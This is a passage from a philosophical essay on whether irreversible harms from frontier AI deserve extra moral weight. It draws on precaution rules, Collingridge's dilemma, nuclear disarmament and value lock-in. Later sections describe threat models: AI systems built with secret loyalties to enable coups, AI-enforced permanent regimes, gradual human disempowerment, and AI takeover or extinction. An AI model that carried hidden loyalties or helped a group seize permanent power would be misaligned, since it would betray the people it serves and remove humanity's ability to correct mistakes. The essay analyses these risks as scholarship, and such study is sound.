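More moderate forms of precaution may even favour launching. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes that when nobody can estimate the probabilities, decision-makers should take a weighted average of the best and worst plausible cases, with a weight, α, on the worst. On Bostrom's figures, launching gives people either 1,400 years of life or none, and never launching gives them 40. Launching has the higher average unless α is above 97%. The calculation is the same as in Bostrom's simplest model, except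 that α, a measure of pessimism, replaces the probability of catastrophe. Farber acknowledges that the rule leads to much less caution when the best case is extremely good.

Jonas's rule forbids staking humanity's existence for an improvement, and curing ageing counts as an improvement because individual deaths from old age, however many, don't threaten that existence. But if the rule applies to every risk, it forbids launching even when the chance of extinction is one in a billion. Millions of people would then die every year for almost no additional safety. The rule is more plausible if it covers only realistic threats, as Gardiner's does, but then someone has to decide how small a risk is acceptable.

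Extra precaution against irreversible harm gives no clear answer if waiting might also end humanity. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a delay allows more time for safety research but prolongs our exposure to other dangers that superintelligence might reduce, such as synthetic biology. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 10% risk of extinction, that launching it in twenty years would have a 4% risk, and that a successful launch removes all other risks. The total risk of waiting is then about 6% if those other risks are 0.1% a year, and about 13% if they are 0.5% a year.

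Both choices then risk humanity's existence, so a strict ban on doing so forbids both, as Sunstein's objection predicts. Jonas's exception for leaders who risk everything to prevent destruction suggests choosing whichever course gives humanity the better chance of surviving. The rule then closely resembles Bostrom's maxipok and requires estimates of probability. It still excludes cures and wealth as reasons for taking the larger risk.

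With that exclusion, the rule requires a twenty-year wait if the other risks are 0.1% a year, and about 1.2 billion people would die during it. Waiting would lower the risk of extinction by about four percentage points, equivalent to preventing some 330 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. If superintelligence could have saved even half of those who died waiting, people now alive would on average do better with an immediate launch. Waiting could still be right, but only if the lives of future people, or the survival of humanity, matter enough to outweigh that loss.

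## The objection that all major technological change is irreversible

Launching superintelligence and delaying it can both cause irreversible losses, so one might conclude that irreversibility is too common to be a special reason against anything. The strong version of this objection is that every loss is irreversible, so calling a loss irreversible doesn't distinguish it from any other. The weaker version is that farming, printing, industry and nuclear weapons were also irreversible, so anyone who gives permanence extra weight would have had to oppose them all.

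### Whether every loss is irreversible

Sunstein illustrates the strong version with two examples. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the time is gone for good. If a project to drill for oil in Alaska starts five years late, nobody can use that oil during those five years. In this sense, spending an afternoon on tennis is as irreversible as losing a species.

But this is only one sense of "irreversible". Manson's *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. A physicist can call the cooling of a cup of coffee irreversible because the heat won't flow back by itself, though anyone can reheat the cup. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that no treatment will restore the nerve. The doctor's statement is useful because it is true of only some injuries.

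Spiekermann accepts that all processes are irreversible in a certain sense, but denies that this makes the idea empty. He is concerned with losses that people can't reverse "in due course". This narrower definition leaves out Jones's tennis, since he can usually do the work tomorrow, but still covers the loss of a species.

This answers the strong version of the objection, but we still know little about how bad a loss is if we know only that it is irreversible. Even filling in a local pond can be irreversible, as Spiekermann showed by comparing it with the Great Barrier Reef.

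The phrase "in due course" hides a judgement about how long is too long, which a critic could object to, but people can state that judgement openly. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* describes two influential studies of climate tipping points that use a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years and an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A change that would take 500 years to undo is irreversible on the political horizon but not on the ethical one. People who disagree about whether it is irreversible may just have different periods in mind.

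The strong version is right that nobody can undo past suffering, and this is true of both gambles. In the correctable gamble, later people end the harm after 50 years, but they can't undo the 5,000 units that people have already suffered. So if the permanent gamble is worse, it must be for some other reason.

### Whether the argument would have condemned farming

The weaker version would be a serious problem for a rule against all irreversible change, but giving extra weight to permanence doesn't prohibit such change. If permanence adds the equivalent of 10 units to an expected harm of 50, an invention with benefits of 200 is still well worth having. Some irreversible changes, such as the eradication of smallpox, are entirely welcome.

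The objection also assumes that if a change is irreversible, its harms can't be corrected. People began farming more than 10,000 years ago, and nobody can undo that now because hunting and gathering couldn't feed today's eight billion people. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, but later people improved their diets and health without giving up agriculture. Printers spread manuals for hunting witches, but critics of witch-hunting printed replies. British governments restricted child labour without closing the factories.

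Leaded petrol is almost the opposite case. Companies began selling it in 1923, and the last country to allow it for cars stopped in 2021. People have almost completely reversed its adoption, which protected later children, but the lead had already permanently damaged the brains of many children who breathed it.

Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, considers a technology fully reversible only if people can stop its further development and spread and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. Leaded petrol meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. Farming fails the first, though people have been able to correct many of its bad outcomes.

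A single technology can also cause both correctable and uncorrectable harms. Industrialization produced unsafe factories, which governments could regulate, and carbon dioxide that will go on warming the planet for centuries. We should therefore ask which of a new technology's possible harms people could correct, rather than whether they could return to the world before it.

### Four measures of reversibility

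We can grade a harm by how hard it would be to reverse, how long reversal would take, what share of humanity it affects, and who keeps the power to act.

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, proposes a similar scale, running from flexibility through rigidity and preclusion to absolute irreversibility. His measures are how long the effects last, how much it costs to revoke the action, and whether anything can substitute for what people lose. Substitution matters a lot for the poplars that Westeren discusses, but less for most harms from technology, where people mainly need to know whether anyone can stop the harm.

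The share of humanity that a harm affects can determine how reversible it is, as well as how large, because outsiders can often repair damage that the victims can't. For example, a country whose harvest fails can import grain, but it couldn't if harvests failed everywhere.

| Harm | Cost of reversal | Time needed | Share of humanity affected | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawbacks of farming, if the only remedy were to abandon it | Billions of people would starve | Many generations | Nearly everyone | Nobody can abolish farming, but farmers and governments can change it |
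| Lead pollution from petrol | Modest, since refiners can use other additives | About 50 years from the first large cuts to the last ban | Most people | National governments |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Moderate, since manufacturers can use other chemicals | About 80 years from the treaty to full recovery | Everyone | Governments acting together |
| The danger from nuclear weapons | Moderate in money, very high in political effort | Probably decades | Everyone | Nine governments |
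| Weaknesses in cryptography | New software and equipment on a great many networks | Years | Billions of internet users | Standards bodies and network operators |

The ozone layer is the most encouraging example. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before chemists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy ozone. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, and a 2022 United Nations assessment expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. The damage was global and will have lasted most of a century, but governments could still correct it because substitutes existed and the atmosphere repairs itself once the chemicals break down. They could not reverse the deaths from skin cancer caused by the extra ultraviolet light.

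Who can stop or change a technology depends on more than the technology itself. Bergen compares the nuclear energy programmes of India, the United States and France, which used broadly similar science. In India, the prime minister and the atomic energy department controlled most decisions, and strict secrecy kept information from possible opponents, so the programme continued. In the United States, safety rules raised costs, new environmental laws helped opponents go to court, and private investors lost interest. Expansion had stopped by the end of the 1970s. In France, the national electricity company took over power stations from the atomic energy commission and changed the main reactor design, but kept nuclear power.

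A society can make a technology more reversible by keeping power and information widely spread. Bergen argues that all technology should ideally be reversible, because it always falls short of what we owe to other people. He adds that safety, justice and efficiency also matter and may conflict with reversibility. This qualification is important because a society that insisted on full reversibility could not have adopted farming.

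### Nuclear weapons and knowledge that people can lose

Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argue that the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb is largely wrong. They accept that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down, like the ability to ride a bicycle. This knowledge is lost if the people who have it die without training successors.

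Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is how hard it was to copy the first bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it. Weapons designers told Mackenzie and Spinardi that even computer programs with up to a million lines couldn't replace human judgement. By the mid-1990s the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

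An experiment in the 1960s suggests otherwise. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information. They succeeded, but they never had to make the plutonium or build the device, so the experiment doesn't refute the claim about practical skills. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede, though, that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude bomb reasonably quickly.

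This evidence suggests that disarmament could turn a ready capability into one that takes years to rebuild, giving other countries time to notice and respond. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) describes a spectrum of how hard rearmament would be. At one end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps the parts. Further along, it gives up its means of producing them, and further still it accepts limits on civilian nuclear power. Ritchie thinks a determined state could probably rearm from any point on the spectrum, so the realistic aim is "adequate" rather than "total" irreversibility.

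Ritchie also points out that a nuclear arsenal lasts only if governments keep paying for it, replacing its parts and training new staff. The invention of nuclear weapons is hard to undo, but the arsenals are easier to dismantle. The deaths in a nuclear war, however, would be permanent without any upkeep, and a large war could cause harm that nobody could correct.

Nuclear weapons give little support to the weaker version of the objection. An argument that would have condemned farming must be mistaken, but many people think the world would have been better off if nobody had built nuclear weapons, so it is hardly absurd to count their possible permanent effects as a reason against building them.

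Knowledge can also be permanent even if most of the danger it creates can be removed. Suppose an AI system found a mathematical weakness in a form of cryptography that protects much of the internet. Nobody could take the discovery back, and even if the system's developer announced the weakness but kept the method secret, other researchers would know there was something to find. But networks could remove most of the danger if they switched in time to standards that the weakness didn't affect. The exception would be encrypted data that someone had already copied and could later decrypt, because the new standards wouldn't protect those copies.

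### Collingridge's dilemma

Correction may be harder than these examples suggest. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to see what needs changing. By the time they do, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a conflict between the conditions needed for knowledge and those needed for control, since many effects become evident only once a technology is widely used.

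Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen all the air pollution and social change that followed. Today the problems are obvious, but cities, jobs and other technologies depend on cars. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes how a similar dependence can build up in electricity supply. Planners expand supply in case demand grows, people get used to plentiful electricity and use more, and the rise in demand seems to prove the planners right.

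Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. If such a decision is wrong, it does little damage, and people can discover the mistake and repair the damage quickly and cheaply. He was wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure. Many small power stations, for example, leave people freer to change course than a few enormous ones. By this standard even the correctable gamble is a poor choice, because people take 50 years to end the harm and suffer 5,000 units of it first.

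Leaded petrol shows that correction can be delayed even when people have some of the knowledge they need while change is still fairly easy. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public health experts warned against it the following year. But Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of one dominant scientist, Kehoe, came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure. His excessive influence set back the response by decades. Keeping a decision correctable therefore also means protecting critics and listening to them.

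Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that Collingridge's advice requires foresight he says we lack. Keeping a technology easy to correct is expensive, and we can't tell whether the expense is worthwhile without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars. Every decision also opens some options and closes others, so we should want useful options, not just more of them. And if a problem is urgent, as the search for an AIDS treatment was, it may be reasonable to accept less flexibility.

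Croy is right that there is a limit to what we should spend on correctability, but a very rough estimate of the risk is often enough to show that the expense is worthwhile. Suppose that making a system easy to withdraw costs 5 units, and that a mistake would do 500 units of damage if nobody could withdraw the system and 50 if somebody could. The expense is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 1.1%. For a catastrophe that would do 500,000 units of damage if nobody could withdraw the system, the chance only has to be above about 0.001%.

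Croy suggests a more moderate rule, that developers should always pursue at least some correctable designs. This could work for cars, since people who regret one kind of engine can switch to another. It works less well for a technology that could do irreversible harm worldwide. If one laboratory releases a dangerous system that nobody can withdraw, a reliable off switch on another laboratory's system hardly helps.

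Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable doesn't give permanence extra weight. He thought people couldn't calculate a new technology's expected gains, but he still valued correctability because it limits the damage from mistakes. If the government already knows that two gambles have equal expected harm, his advice gives it no further reason to prefer the correctable one.

### Degrees and thresholds

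Wronging people irreversibly can still be a distinct wrong even if reversibility comes in degrees, because many wrongs do. Some lies are worse than others, and some cases are borderline, but lying is still a distinct wrong. Davis also allowed for degrees when he distinguished punishments that a state can undo completely from those it can only substantially make up for.

One response is to let the extra weight grow as correction becomes harder. Suppose complete irreversibility adds 1,000 units to a harm, and the harm in the correctable gamble is a tenth as irreversible because people need 50 years to end it. At a 1% chance, this adds 10 units to the permanent gamble and 1 to the correctable one, for totals of 60 and 51. The government should then accept up to 9 units of extra expected harm to avoid the permanent gamble, instead of the 10 it would accept if the correctable harm were perfectly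 reversible.

However, most of the scale measures things that expected harm already includes. A harm is larger if it is harder to reverse, lasts longer or affects more people, so giving these features extra weight would count them twice. The power to act is an exception, because it can differ between populations that suffer equally for equally long. One population could suffer because it keeps voting for a bad policy, and another because nobody will let it vote. The right to an open future gives the second population an additional complaint.

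A threshold is harder to defend if it depends only on time. Suppose a harm counts as irreversible, and is therefore 1,000 units worse, if it takes more than 100 years to reverse. If the harm has a 1% chance of occurring, a government should give up the equivalent of 10 units to shorten the delay from 101 years to 99, on top of what it would give up to prevent two years of harm. Shortening the delay from 99 years to one would not justify the extra 10 units. It is hard to believe that the moral importance of two years depends so much on which two years they are.

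Somewhat arbitrary time limits can still be useful in law. For example, France requires nuclear waste disposal to stay reversible for at least a hundred years, and engineers can design a repository to meet that requirement and inspectors can check whether they have. A regulator could also demand stronger evidence of safety before anyone risks an outcome that people couldn't reverse within, say, fifty years. Such a rule wouldn't imply that the fifty-year cutoff has moral significance in itself.

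The most defensible moral threshold is the point at which nobody who might want to correct a harm has any realistic means of doing so. Until then, people can still decide whether correction is worth it, even if it may take decades and great sacrifices. This threshold is blurred too, as Greaves's regime with a 1% chance of being overthrown shows, but crossing it removes that choice rather than only making correction take longer. Where frontier AI falls on the scale therefore depends on whether people could still withdraw it after something went wrong. Extinction is clearly beyond the threshold, while a dictatorship is beyond it only if its subjects, and everyone who might help them, have no realistic way left to remove it.

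## Permanent lock-in of values or power without extinction

Several researchers think advanced AI could make permanent regimes possible. No ruler has ever achieved one, though several have tried. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. If no regime can last forever, extinction may be the only permanent catastrophe, and the right to an open future would matter much less, because it counts against permanent dictatorship but not against extinction.

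### What counts as lock-in

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define an important feature of the long-term future as locked in at a certain time if how it would turn out was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They judge uncertainty from the standpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and treats only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random. If an event raises this observer's estimate of a regime's chance of lasting a million years from 40% to 99%, the event has locked the regime in.

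Ord defined lock-in differently, as a point after which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden et al. avoid this definition because it depends on who is able to make the change. Under their definition, a regime can be locked in even if its ruler could end it at any time, as long as he is very unlikely to want to.

The definition is useful for prediction but misses a moral difference. It treats a constitution that free citizens keep renewing the same as one that machines force on them, although only the second prevents people from correcting a mistake. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix one's current values from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind.

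### How AI could preserve a regime

"AGI and Lock-In" (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) argues that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), people could build institutions that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Such an institution would have to preserve its values, keep acting on them and survive. The paper argues that this is feasible, but does not predict that anyone will do it.

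Once the people who wrote a constitution are dead, nobody can ask them how to apply it to a technology they never imagined. A stored digital mind could answer such questions. It might be a copy of a human brain, or an AI that had discussed hard cases at length with the founders. Copying errors need not build up over the centuries, because a computer can keep several copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong about once in two billion. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would have to keep its copies far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

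Institutions have always relied on people to carry out their aims, and people have aims of their own. AI systems might be more reliable if their builders had solved the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend. But the systems' values might still drift as they learned. To guard against this, an institution facing an important decision could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it what it needed to know and follow its judgement. It could also brief several copies differently and let them argue, or return systems that do routine work to a well-tested state. In an extreme case, it could keep its systems away from any reasoning that might change their values, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy.

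To survive, the institution would need protection from disasters and rivals. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that it starts with unchallenged military and economic power. Natural disasters rarely threaten a whole civilisation. Those that do mostly fill the air with enough dust to block out the sun for a few years, which machines with other sources of energy could survive. The institution would also have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competing power or settling space beyond its control. Even then, it couldn't guarantee its safety from aliens.

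The three consider the arguments about memory and survival solid, but are less sure about drift because they can't rule out every possible cause of it. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by halting all economic and technological progress. Failing to solve alignment wouldn't necessarily keep the future open, either. If people kept building more capable systems that they couldn't control, humanity might permanently lose power to those systems.

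### MacAskill's mechanisms

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes what rulers could do with such technology. A dominant country could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, design every military and police robot to obey it and store copies of the AGI in many places. The country could then reload the original to check whether later versions still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

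Immortality would remove the problem of succession. A digital Stalin could live indefinitely and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But a longer life alone might not keep a ruler in power. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, so immortality would matter mainly to a ruler who had already dealt with rebels and rivals.

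Rulers who did die could design their successors. Until now, each generation has grown up with somewhat different values from the last, but people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their children. People may also learn to modify themselves. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might lead many others to make themselves unable to hold views their community despises.

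A global concentration of power would remove outside competition. It would also remove much of the pressure to justify one's views, because a world dictator would never have to listen to critics. MacAskill adds that people who seize such power are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic. Even without a single ruler, the distribution of power could become permanent if defence were much easier than attack. Whoever first settled a star system might then keep it indefinitely.

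A regime wouldn't need all these abilities at the start. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". But longer periods alone don't make a regime permanent. If it has a 10% chance of falling in each period, it has about a 35% chance of surviving the first ten, which together last more than 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If it instead halves the risk each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

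### How much this century may settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, the variance is 2,500. A one-in-three chance that some event this century will settle which future occurs would reduce the expected variance by a third. So would an event that was certain to happen but only moved the chance of the good future from 50% to either 79% or 21%. His estimate is therefore compatible with a moderate risk of total lock-in or with near certainty of something much weaker. He presents the estimate as his own view, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

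He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, and he denies that extinction is uniquely permanent. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. On those figures, the chance that it would stay empty is below about 25%, so preventing extinction would mostly affect who lives here. An AI system that killed everyone would probably also build a civilisation, so anyone who thinks that outcome worse than human survival is comparing two lasting civilisations.

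If MacAskill is right, the expected harm of extinction is smaller than it first appears, but extinction would still be permanent for humanity. A civilisation descended from raccoons could not bring us back, and if Frick is right that humanity is valuable for its own sake, it would not replace what was lost. MacAskill's argument is a better reason to take lock-in seriously than to think extinction can be undone.

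### Coups and the gradual loss of influence

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have normally needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. A head of state could replace them with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies later came to rely on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion or weapons design. A successful coup wouldn't be permanent by itself, but it would give its leaders a chance to use the mechanisms MacAskill describes.

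*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could also lose its influence without anyone planning it. People influence large institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because the institutions need them. Workers receive roughly 60% of America's national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of its economy, so businesses have to employ people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even totalitarian regimes need people to staff their security forces.

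AI could remove this dependence. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to those that let AI decide. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might be able to ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich states can because they hardly tax theirs. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme version in which elites no longer need other people's labour and so have no reason to keep paying for public education.

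Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or what governments do. In the absolute kind, they struggle to get land, energy or food because machines can put the same resources to more profitable use. Problems in one institution can also make problems in others harder to fix. For example, voters might want laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of that profit opposing those laws.

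Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, resist and change their minds about technology, and even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke serious conflict before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. But resistance has to come early enough, because a strike works only while employers need workers, and by the time most people notice the harm, they may have little leverage left. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be weaker if governments that drew most of their revenue from AI companies still answered to voters as much as before, and stronger if strikes in highly automated industries stopped winning concessions.

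The two routes also differ in who is to blame. The leaders of a coup deliberately take away other people's power, whereas in a gradual loss each company that replaces a worker contributes very little, and perhaps nobody intends the result. If permanently locking in the future is a distinct wrong, it is much easier to say who commits it in a coup. In the gradual case, the best candidates are governments that see the danger and do nothing while they can still prevent it.

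### Whether a locked-in order would last

The most natural objection to lock-in is that nothing in history has stayed fixed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball bounces unpredictably but always settles into a slot. The analogy shows that past change needn't continue, but the ball settles because friction slows it, so he still has to show that something is slowing social change. Finnveden et al. argue that advanced technology or a world government could remove each of the main causes of past upheaval, including invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion. We can partly test this argument already. If governments with extensive surveillance and automated policing fall as often as other governments, past upheaval is probably still good evidence that future societies will change.

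They also argue that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, a society that lasts long enough will almost certainly enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. This is correct, but it assumes stable states are very hard to leave. If societies also left them at a rate of 0.1% a year, a society would spend half its time in one in the long run. The argument doesn't establish that lock-in is possible, only that it is likely to happen eventually if it is possible.

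Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it stops working well unless programmers keep altering it. The software comparison supports only part of Hanson's case, because old programs usually fail when the systems around them change, while the code itself can stay unchanged. It therefore casts little doubt on whether a regime could store its values, but more on whether it could keep applying them in a changing world.

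Developers could gather evidence on whether an AI system's values can stay stable permanently by running many copies of it on very long tasks and comparing their later judgements with the original's. If the copies' judgements diverged, and fresh copies of the original disagreed about which were right, permanent stability would look much less plausible.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the related problem of how to distinguish healthy development in an AI system's values from drift or manipulation. A regime could avoid this problem by treating every departure from the original values as drift. That would be the most reliable way to prevent drift, but it would reject moral discoveries along with errors, so mistakes in the original values could not be corrected.

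Competition may be harder to eliminate than ageing or rebellion. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, considers it the source of change most likely to survive advanced technology, since a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad. But competition might end if the first country to automate research gained the equivalent of centuries of progress in a few months, or if the great powers agreed to divide up space. Evidence on how quickly rivals catch up with the leading AI developer, and on whether countries can verify agreements about AI, would help show whether competition is likely to last.

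Continued competition wouldn't necessarily leave the future open, either. Karnofsky suggests that it could fill the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings, who would do little except strive for resources. Hanson also thinks competition might eventually settle on a fixed set of values, but expects this to happen much faster if central powers regulate competition. MacAskill has suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. Enforcing them would risk a small group making the arrangement permanent, a danger Hanson also sees in the long reflection.

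These objections are strongest against claims that lock-in would last millions or trillions of years. The moral question doesn't depend on its lasting that long, since even a thousand-year regime would be permanent for its subjects.

### People designed to approve

MacAskill thinks that people living under a dictatorship after the arrival of AGI would more likely support it than secretly hate it, because their rulers would have designed them to support it. They wouldn't ask for redress or want to correct anything. On Westeren's account of autonomy, they are wronged because somebody deliberately fixed what they would value, but they would deny that they had been wronged.

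The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas considered a smaller version of this problem in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), where he holds that "No dependence on another person must be irreversible". He imagines parents who choose a child's genes to suit their plans for the child's life. All parents try to shape their children, but a girl whose parents bring her up to be a musician can argue with them, and as an adult she can reject their reasons. If they choose her genes instead, she can't argue with a gene, and she can never stand in the same relation to her parents as they do to her, because she can't choose their genes.

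Irreversibility is essential to this objection. In reply to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Habermas accepts that the objection would no longer apply if the daughter could painlessly undo the change. He also says that intensive childhood training is open to the same criticism if its effects really are as lasting as those of genetic design. He therefore objects to irrevocable decisions about someone else's life, whether or not they involve genes. This would give permanence extra weight, because such a decision could be wrong even if it made the child's life no worse.

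Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy doubted that it should matter to someone whether her talents came from a designer or from chance. Habermas answered that if a designer chose them, she may no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. This seems true of someone who resents the choice. But Habermas accepted that a child who adopts her parents' plan as her own won't feel alienated by it, and a regime could make sure that everyone adopted its plan in the same way.

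Habermas comes closer to this case when he discusses someone designed "from the ground up", who has no earlier identity from which to object. He argues that other people can still object on her behalf, because nobody knows enough about another person's future to decide in advance what possibilities she should have. This argument rests partly on ignorance, which expected harm can take into account. But he also insists that anyone who might benefit from such a decision "must always preserve the ability to say no". A contented subject keeps that ability only if she could come to oppose the regime, for example after hearing a good argument against it.

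In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on anyone's feeling of alienation. Bales imagines AI systems that matter morally and are designed to want only to serve people. The servants are happy and free to leave, but Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, because autonomy depends partly on where a person's desires came from. In an example from Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises a student, Beth, to make her as hard-working as her colleague Ann. The two now have much the same psychology, but only Ann's way of life seems to be her own.

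Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve. Similarly, people bred labradors to enjoy fetching, and few of us think this wrongs the dogs. Bales replies that labradors also want many things that have nothing to do with their owners. The subjects of a pleasant dictatorship might be more like labradors than like Bales's servants. They could have their own friends, hobbies and ambitions, along with one loyalty they could never give up.

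Whether subjects with implanted loyalty are wronged depends on what makes an implanted desire objectionable. Mele objects to implanted desires that the person can't shed. By this test, the subjects' loyalty is not their own, though the rest of their lives may be. Bales cares more about whether the designer respected them. A ruler who stays in power by making people loyal treats them as tools. But Bales suspects that someone could choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy, if they did so for its own good and left it substantial freedom to decide how to flourish.

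The non-identity problem arises here too, because a subject with a very different character would have been a different person. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off, as when a husband secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier. That example is only partly convincing, because the wife already exists and has made a choice that he overrides. Bales takes a better example from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Most of us would condemn them even if the child's life was better than no life.

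The subjects' approval therefore doesn't seem to excuse the rulers, who can't justify their power with consent they manufactured. But it does affect how bad the regime is, because people who spend their lives longing for freedom suffer in a way that contented subjects don't. Any measure of the harm should count that suffering.

### Whether a good lock-in would still be wrong

A locked-in order might also be a good one. MacAskill mentions the possibility that the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on the liberal ideas of its founders. Its leaders might think it reckless not to make these institutions permanent, because a fascist movement could otherwise take over later.

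Most objections to permanently fixing a social order concern the outcome, since the founders might be wrong or circumstances might change. To find out whether fixing the order is wrong in itself, we have to set those worries aside. Imagine two societies with the same excellent constitution. In one, citizens could amend it but never want to. In the other, machines would block any amendment, but nobody ever proposes one. People in the two societies fare equally well for a thousand years, so expected harm gives no reason to prefer either.

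John Locke described a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with a friend he has been longing to see, and locked in. He wakes up and is glad to stay, not knowing that he can't leave. Whoever locked the door seems to have wronged him, although he has lost nothing he wanted. The builders of the second society seem to wrong every later generation in a similar way, by making a decision that those people were entitled to make themselves.

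This intuition may not be entirely reliable, because it is hard to believe that nobody would want to change a constitution for a thousand years, and anyone who doubts it is again thinking about possible harm. The intuition also seems weaker if the order fixes very little. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Like a permanent ban on slavery, such an order could protect people's ability to correct other mistakes. Its builders would take far less from later people than if they also settled how those people should live.

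Changing the permanent gamble can test whether anything is wrong with it apart from its outcome. Suppose its harm falls from 5 units a year to nothing, so that it carries a 1% chance of a pleasant order that nobody can change. Its expected harm is then zero, and someone who counts only expected harm must prefer it to a correctable gamble with an expected harm of even one unit. Accepting that one unit to keep later people in charge seems reasonable, and anyone who would do so thinks that making the order permanent is a wrong in itself. But the original correctable gamble has an expected harm of 50. Preferring that one is much harder to defend, because the government would have to accept a 1% chance of fifty terrible years to avoid a 1% chance of giving later generations a constitution they would have kept anyway.

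## Whether frontier AI differs from ordinary risky technology

Extinction and permanent dictatorship matter for decisions about AI only if AI could cause them before anyone managed to intervene. People have made most technologies safer by seeing what went wrong and fixing it. If they can do the same with frontier AI (today's most capable general systems and the more capable ones companies are building), most of its failures will be correctable. Some researchers think people would be unable to correct the first large failure.

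### Trial and error

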